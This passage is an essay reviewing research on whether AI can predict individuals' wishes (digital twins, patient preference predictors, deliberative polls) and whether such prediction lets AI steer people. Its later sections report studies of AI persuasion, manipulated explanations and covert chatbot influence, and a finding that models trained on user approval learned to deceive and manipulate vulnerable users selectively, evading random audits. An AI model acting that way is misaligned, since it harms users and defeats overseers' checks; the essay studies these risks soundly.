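Centaur's data contain little about who the participants were, such as their age or personality. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money, and repeated both two weeks later. The current version of the study gives each person's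 material to Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, withholding the answers it has to predict, and asks it to answer as that person would.

The table gives the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey of attitudes.

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
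| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation that used both interview and survey reached 92% of people's own consistency (72.8 ÷ 79.5). Giving everybody the most common answer would already reach 75%. The simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points).

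A better AI system could predict people's choices more accurately than people repeat them. Suppose Fred chooses between two boxes, with an independent 90% chance of picking the left one each time. Two of his choices will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but anyone who always predicts "left" will be right 90% of the time.

The interviews did not help predict behavior in the games, in which participants decided things like how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation's average error was 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated people's choices were too close to those that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. That would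 be a problem for an AI that has to learn both what people are like and what they wish they were like.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each "digital twin" was a language model that had read one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, the twins' accuracy was 71.7%, about 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, and compared 164 measured outcomes with the twins' answers.

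Each twin, a model given 500 of a person's answers about their life, was scored on how close its answers were to that person's own. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The 500 answers therefore raised the model's average score by 0.014.

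The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. The average correlation between their answers and people's was about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the model with no personal information, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Peng and colleagues compare the 0.20 figure to the correlation between height and intelligence. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

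Park and colleagues got more encouraging results, perhaps because their survey questions were closer to what participants had already discussed. Their best simulation matched the person it represented 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they represented. The two studies used different models and measures, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the interviews.

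### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A system can also predict a population's overall choices accurately while giving almost no information about how its members differ. Suppose 80 out of 100 people will say yes. A system that predicts 80 yeses but assigns them to people at random gets the total exactly right, but is right about an individual only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Predicting yes for everybody would be right 80% of the time. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in twins of the same kind, which could reproduce the average effects of experiments but gave little information about which people would differ from the average.

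*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that, on kinds of survey it saw in training, correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time. About 6% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. These results give some support to Yudkowsky's hope that humanity's shared wishes are easier to predict than any one person's.

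The averages are much less reliable on new subjects. In Peng's studies, the twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins estimated the human average about as well as a sample of ten people would. Many of their errors were in the same direction, so averaging wouldn't remove them. The twins knew too much, trusted other people too readily and were more comfortable than real people with hiring by algorithm.

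### What an unconscious patient would want

When a patient is unconscious, relatives in many countries must choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a counterfactual question, what the patient would decide if able to, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. CEV likewise combines a question about what people would want with a claim that an AI should act on the answer.

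Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would choose. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that their predictions matched patients' answers a median of 71% of the time, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. Even high accuracy may not reflect much knowledge of the patient. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 96% of relatives correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

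A study led by Georg Starke, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build the first machine-learning system that predicts whether people over 50 would want doctors to try to restart their hearts. The Technical University of Munich, in *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, reports that the system did at least as well as the participants' relatives. A news article, *Can AI Surrogates Help Make Life-or-Death Medical Decisions?* (2025), gives its accuracy as up to 70%. How impressive that is depends on how many people gave the most common answer.

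According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could predict. A system that perfectly reproduced what somebody said five years ago could therefore still be wrong about what they would want now.

The ethical dispute is partly about what evidence should be used to predict a patient's preferences. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, trace the statistical predictor to a formal proposal in 2014 by Annette Rid and David Wendler, who wanted to use facts such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that a patient's own values might have nothing to do with what similar people want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a language model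 trained on material from the individual patient.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personal model doesn't solve the problem. If the patient's messages show what they wanted, the family can read the messages. If they don't, the model's output will sound like the patient but at best reflect what people in general want. This is also a serious objection to CEV, because CEV is supposed to find wishes that nobody has written down.

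The dilemma leaves out indirect evidence, however. In the study by Park and colleagues, the model could infer that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. A patient's messages might likewise show how they weighed pain against time with their family, even if they never mentioned a ventilator. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that there is often no medically best option, so the decision depends on that kind of weighing. But as the chain of inference gets longer, it becomes harder to tell the patient's reasoning from the model's.

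Better predictions would still leave open who should decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that the relatives, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Funer and Hempeler would put more effort into helping people record their wishes while they can, which avoids much of the guesswork, though nobody can record what they would want after another fifty years of growing up.

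### Predicting a change of mind

Nearly all these tests compare a prediction with something a person actually said or did. In studies of how well relatives predict patients' choices, researchers ask patients who can still speak what they would want in imaginary emergencies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that there is no way to find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, and CEV would change much more about a person than the ability to speak.

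Deliberative polls come closer to testing this. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a deliberative poll is meant to show what a representative group of the public would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. Organisers ask people their opinions, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and ask again. The second set of answers records what some slightly better-informed people actually thought.

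In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether language models could predict such changes. Their test used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters discussed subjects such as immigration and healthcare. The researchers gave five models a short description of each participant, based on 13 facts such as party, age and income, and had the models answer as that person with and without the event's briefing material.

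On five questions about supporters of the other party, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The table compares this change with the models' predictions and with a forecast that nobody will change.

| Forecast | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
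| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

A forecast of no change was more accurate than any of the five models. GPT-5.1 predicted that balanced information would make people more hostile, while three others greatly overestimated how much it would reduce hostility. Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini predicted that hostility would fall by 0.75 points, more than three times as much as it fell among people who had spent the event discussing politics. The models' predictions therefore weren't based on how a person would respond to the arguments.

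These results show that a model can give plausible answers for people as they are and still be badly wrong about how they would change. They don't show that this kind of prediction is impossible. The models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and 13 facts provide much less information than a two-hour interview. The real participants also talked to one another and questioned experts, while the models mostly had only the written briefing.

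In a stronger test, researchers would interview participants at length and record the AI's predictions for each of them before the event. Some participants would answer twice without deliberating, so that researchers could separate real changes of mind from ordinary inconsistency. Others would hear the same arguments in a different order, and the AI would have to predict whether the order affected their answers. Doing well would be good evidence that the AI could extrapolate a short way, roughly as far as Fred's views would move if a friend explained something to him.

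### Checking an answer that nobody will ever give

An AI that predicts people's choices well over a short period might not do so over a long one. Researchers could extend the test by giving an AI interviews from decades ago and asking it to predict what the same people think now, provided it had never seen the later answers. People change for many reasons, including exhaustion and bad company, so the test would show whether the AI could predict the changes but not which of them were improvements.

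If the AI knows things that nobody can yet teach people, researchers could not hold a second interview or ask the improved Fred twice to measure his consistency.

Comparing several AI systems might expose some mistakes, but systems with similar training can share a bias. Peng's studies could identify the digital twins' excessive knowledge and comfort with hiring algorithms as errors because the real people had answered the same questions. Wiser versions of those people have given no answers to compare. If an AI predicted that they would know a great deal and be happy to trust algorithms, it might be right about wisdom, or it might be attributing its own opinions to them. Objections from the real people wouldn't settle the matter, because CEV expects people to disagree with their wiser selves on some questions.

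## Whether predicting people's choices makes it possible to change them

A system that can predict how people will respond today may be able to change what they choose, even if it knows nothing about what they would want if they were wiser. Some researchers have tested this by building a model of how people choose, using it to find ways to shift their choices, and trying those on new people. Others have had AI systems argue with people, with and without access to information about the person.

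### Games run by a model of the player

In the most direct test, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict people's next moves in a simple game. They then trained a second program, the "adversary", to control the game, using the network in place of people. Finally, they put the adversary in charge of games with new players recruited online.

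In the first game, a player chooses 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right, and some choices earn a cent. The adversary had to make the player favour one square while putting exactly 25 rewards on each. The network had learned from 484 people. The adversary got 157 new players to choose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. It did this mostly by placing rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

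In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how a particular player was doing. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round the player invests up to 20 units, the experimenter triples the investment, and the adversary decides how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible paid back generously at first, then cut its payments, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that paid back at random. Another adversary, trained to equalize the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can also be used to make outcomes fairer.

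Dezfouli's team also ran simulations, which suggest that a better model gives an adversary more power, at least over simulated players. In the game with two squares, the adversary trained on the model of people got that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time. An adversary trained on a simple learning program got the same model to choose the target 58.1% of the time, about 18 percentage points less.

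A contest using the same game, however, suggests that changing people's choices doesn't require a model that predicts them. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the contest in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether mathematical models of choice can influence people more efficiently than psychological rules of thumb. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They guessed that people like to find a pattern, and designed their program around that guess without fitting a model to anyone's choices. It rewarded every second choice of the target square, then every third, and so on, and broke off the pattern when the player strayed. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure Dezfouli and colleagues got with a trained network.

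So a trained model may not add much to a good guess about human nature, at least in a game this simple. Knowing the individual may not add much either. *Behind RaCaS*, the winners' account of the contest, reports that another of their entries fixed all the rewards in advance, with no information about what the player was doing, and still got about 64%, or 14 of the roughly 20 points. The two entries used different patterns, so the comparison is only rough.

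The stakes were also tiny. Players facing the winning program earned about as many rewards as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned about three more rewards, so being steered cost people about three cents.

A model can predict people's choices well and still be useless for steering them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), an evaluation of Centaur, describes a model that repeats a player's last choice with some fixed probability. It predicts people reasonably well in one standard task, but it ignores rewards, so an adversary couldn't use it to decide which rewards to offer.

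### Altering the reasons an AI gives

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied judgements people make with an AI's advice, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The AI makes a recommendation and shows how much each fact about the defendant contributed to it. Li and Yin trained models on the decisions of 272 people across four tasks, which predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. They then used the models to find explanations that would push people towards a chosen answer, without changing the recommendation.

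The altered explanations could make people's judgements significantly less fair to one group. When Li and Yin aimed for correct answers instead, the explanations improved people's decisions in most of the tasks. People generally didn't notice anything odd in either case.

This is some of the best evidence for the worry, because fairly crude models were enough to influence people and the influence was hard to see. But Li and Yin compared their explanations only with ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't show that more accurate models would have had more influence. The participants were also judging strangers or snippets of text, fifteen in a row, for a one-dollar bonus.

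### How far AI systems can persuade people

The largest persuasion experiments use conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, the AI moved their ratings by 9.4 points. In a follow-up to one part of the study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

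One method the researchers tested is close to the formula for steering given earlier. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table compares this method with other changes to the AI.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
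|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Picking replies by predicted effect, with open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking replies by predicted effect, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.4 |

Predicting people's responses increased the AI's influence. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, which made that model at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. But telling the AI to use more facts increased its influence at least as much.

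Choosing replies this way also made the open models' claims slightly less accurate. But the models don't seem to have persuaded people through false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An AI with a fixed honesty constraint might therefore be about as persuasive as one without it.

### What the AI gains by knowing the individual

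The last row of the table is a better test of whether an AI that can predict a particular person can control that person, because it separates the effect of personal information from general persuasiveness. The AI knew the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and political party. This information added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect, and none of the ways of using it added more than 1 point.

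*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems much more worrying. People debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about the person they were debating. According to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing someone's agreement. If a human succeeds half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64% of the time.

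Without the personal information, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Both results compare GPT-4 with humans, so neither directly measures the effect of the information. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it, and the difference between those two can be quite uncertain even if only one of the leads over humans is significant.

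Other results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so relying on a bad model of someone can make an appeal less effective than using no model. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that matching political ads to people's personalities made the ads seem slightly more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats that as a different outcome from whether anyone's opinion changed.

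Tailoring messages can help only if people respond differently to the same message and the AI can tell who will respond to which. Suppose half of a population responds to message P 60% of the time and to message Q 40% of the time, and the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message would work 50% of the time. An AI that always identified which half a person belonged to would succeed 60% of the time. If it identified the correct half only 60% of the time, it would succeed 52% of the time (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%), a gain of 2 percentage points instead of 10.

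I think this explains much of why the effects are small. In Peng's study of digital twins, 500 answers from a person barely improved a model's predictions of that person's other answers. An AI with nine facts and an opinion presumably knows even less about how someone will respond to an argument. The small effects are good news about current systems, but they don't show how much a very accurate model of Fred would add. As the survey points out, a persuader with personal information has strictly more options than one without it, so a better question is which way of using the information works best.

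### Getting people to act

Changing people's answers to a survey is easier than changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

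These effects are large, but the methods that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI was largely getting people to act on wishes they already had, so the signatures are weak evidence that preferences changed. The signatures do show that an AI could affect a vote without changing what anyone wants, by choosing which people to encourage.

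In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, finance and health, and some choices involved real money. The AI changed both beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. The results also varied by topic and country, so a system that had learned to influence people in one setting might do badly in another.

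Both experiments paid people to take part, and the decisions had fairly low stakes. Neither experiment shows that an AI could persuade people to make a great sacrifice, or keep them committed to it for years.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used a setting closer to daily life. For four weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot they had built as a general assistant. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal version and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

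| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. But if 60% of that effect faded within a month, roughly as in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 would remain, still four times the covert effect.

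The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never heard about it. Those who did hear about it didn't change much either, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. They were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

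The study by Velez and colleagues is the strongest evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics with a few hidden instructions. It is weaker evidence on whether predicting people's choices helps to change them, because the researchers didn't compare their chatbot with one that knew nothing about its users' opinions. They also deliberately kept their chatbot restrained, and used only written instructions rather than training it to persuade.

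### Systems that learn to please

An AI can learn to influence people without being told to if its training rewards it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. The models had the kind of incentive that the formal argument about steering describes, and they could also predict which people manipulation would work on.

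Such targeting would be hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who checks 20 random users' conversations has a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98²⁰). Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by tracking changes in how a chatbot answers the same questions. That should work if the chatbot treats everyone alike, but not if it manipulates only people unlike the auditors. Williams and Carroll also found that extra safety training and filtering by other AI models helped in some cases but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

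The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what a system can learn to attempt but not how often it would succeed with real people. There is evidence that real people reward at least the milder forms of this behavior. *I understand your perspective* (2026) cites 2024 research in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views, and sometimes chose a flattering answer over a correct one. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes another study, in which users preferred models trained on user preferences to models that only had some information about the users. That preference alone doesn't show whether the models served people better or flattered them.

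### From chatbots to a superintelligence

None of these systems was anything like a superintelligence, so extrapolating from them is hard. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points would take nearly a million times as much computing power. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training, so a superintelligence might find much better methods without being much larger. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded, beyond which greater intelligence would not help.

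A superintelligence might not need to tailor its arguments to each person. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made a decision about a fictional situation they knew nothing about. An AI assistant was likelier than an expert to change their minds, and they deferred to it more readily, even when it didn't tailor its advice. People would probably defer even more to a machine they knew to be wiser than any expert. Yudkowsky's silent AI would at least avoid this kind of influence.

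Velez's chatbot had to wait for a user to raise a suitable topic, but an AI that sets the background rules of everyone's life wouldn't, even if it never spoke. The games with two squares, though trivial, are a better comparison in that the adversary never argued with the players and only controlled what happened when they chose.

People can sometimes learn to resist being steered. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023) reports that players who repeatedly faced the same persuader made better decisions over time. But in the contest, the winning program's influence grew through most of the 100 choices. One likely reason is that players saw only the result of the square they chose, and the program placed the other square's rewards on turns when they were unlikely to choose it. People living under a superintelligence's rules would have the same difficulty, because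 they couldn't see how their lives would have gone under different rules.
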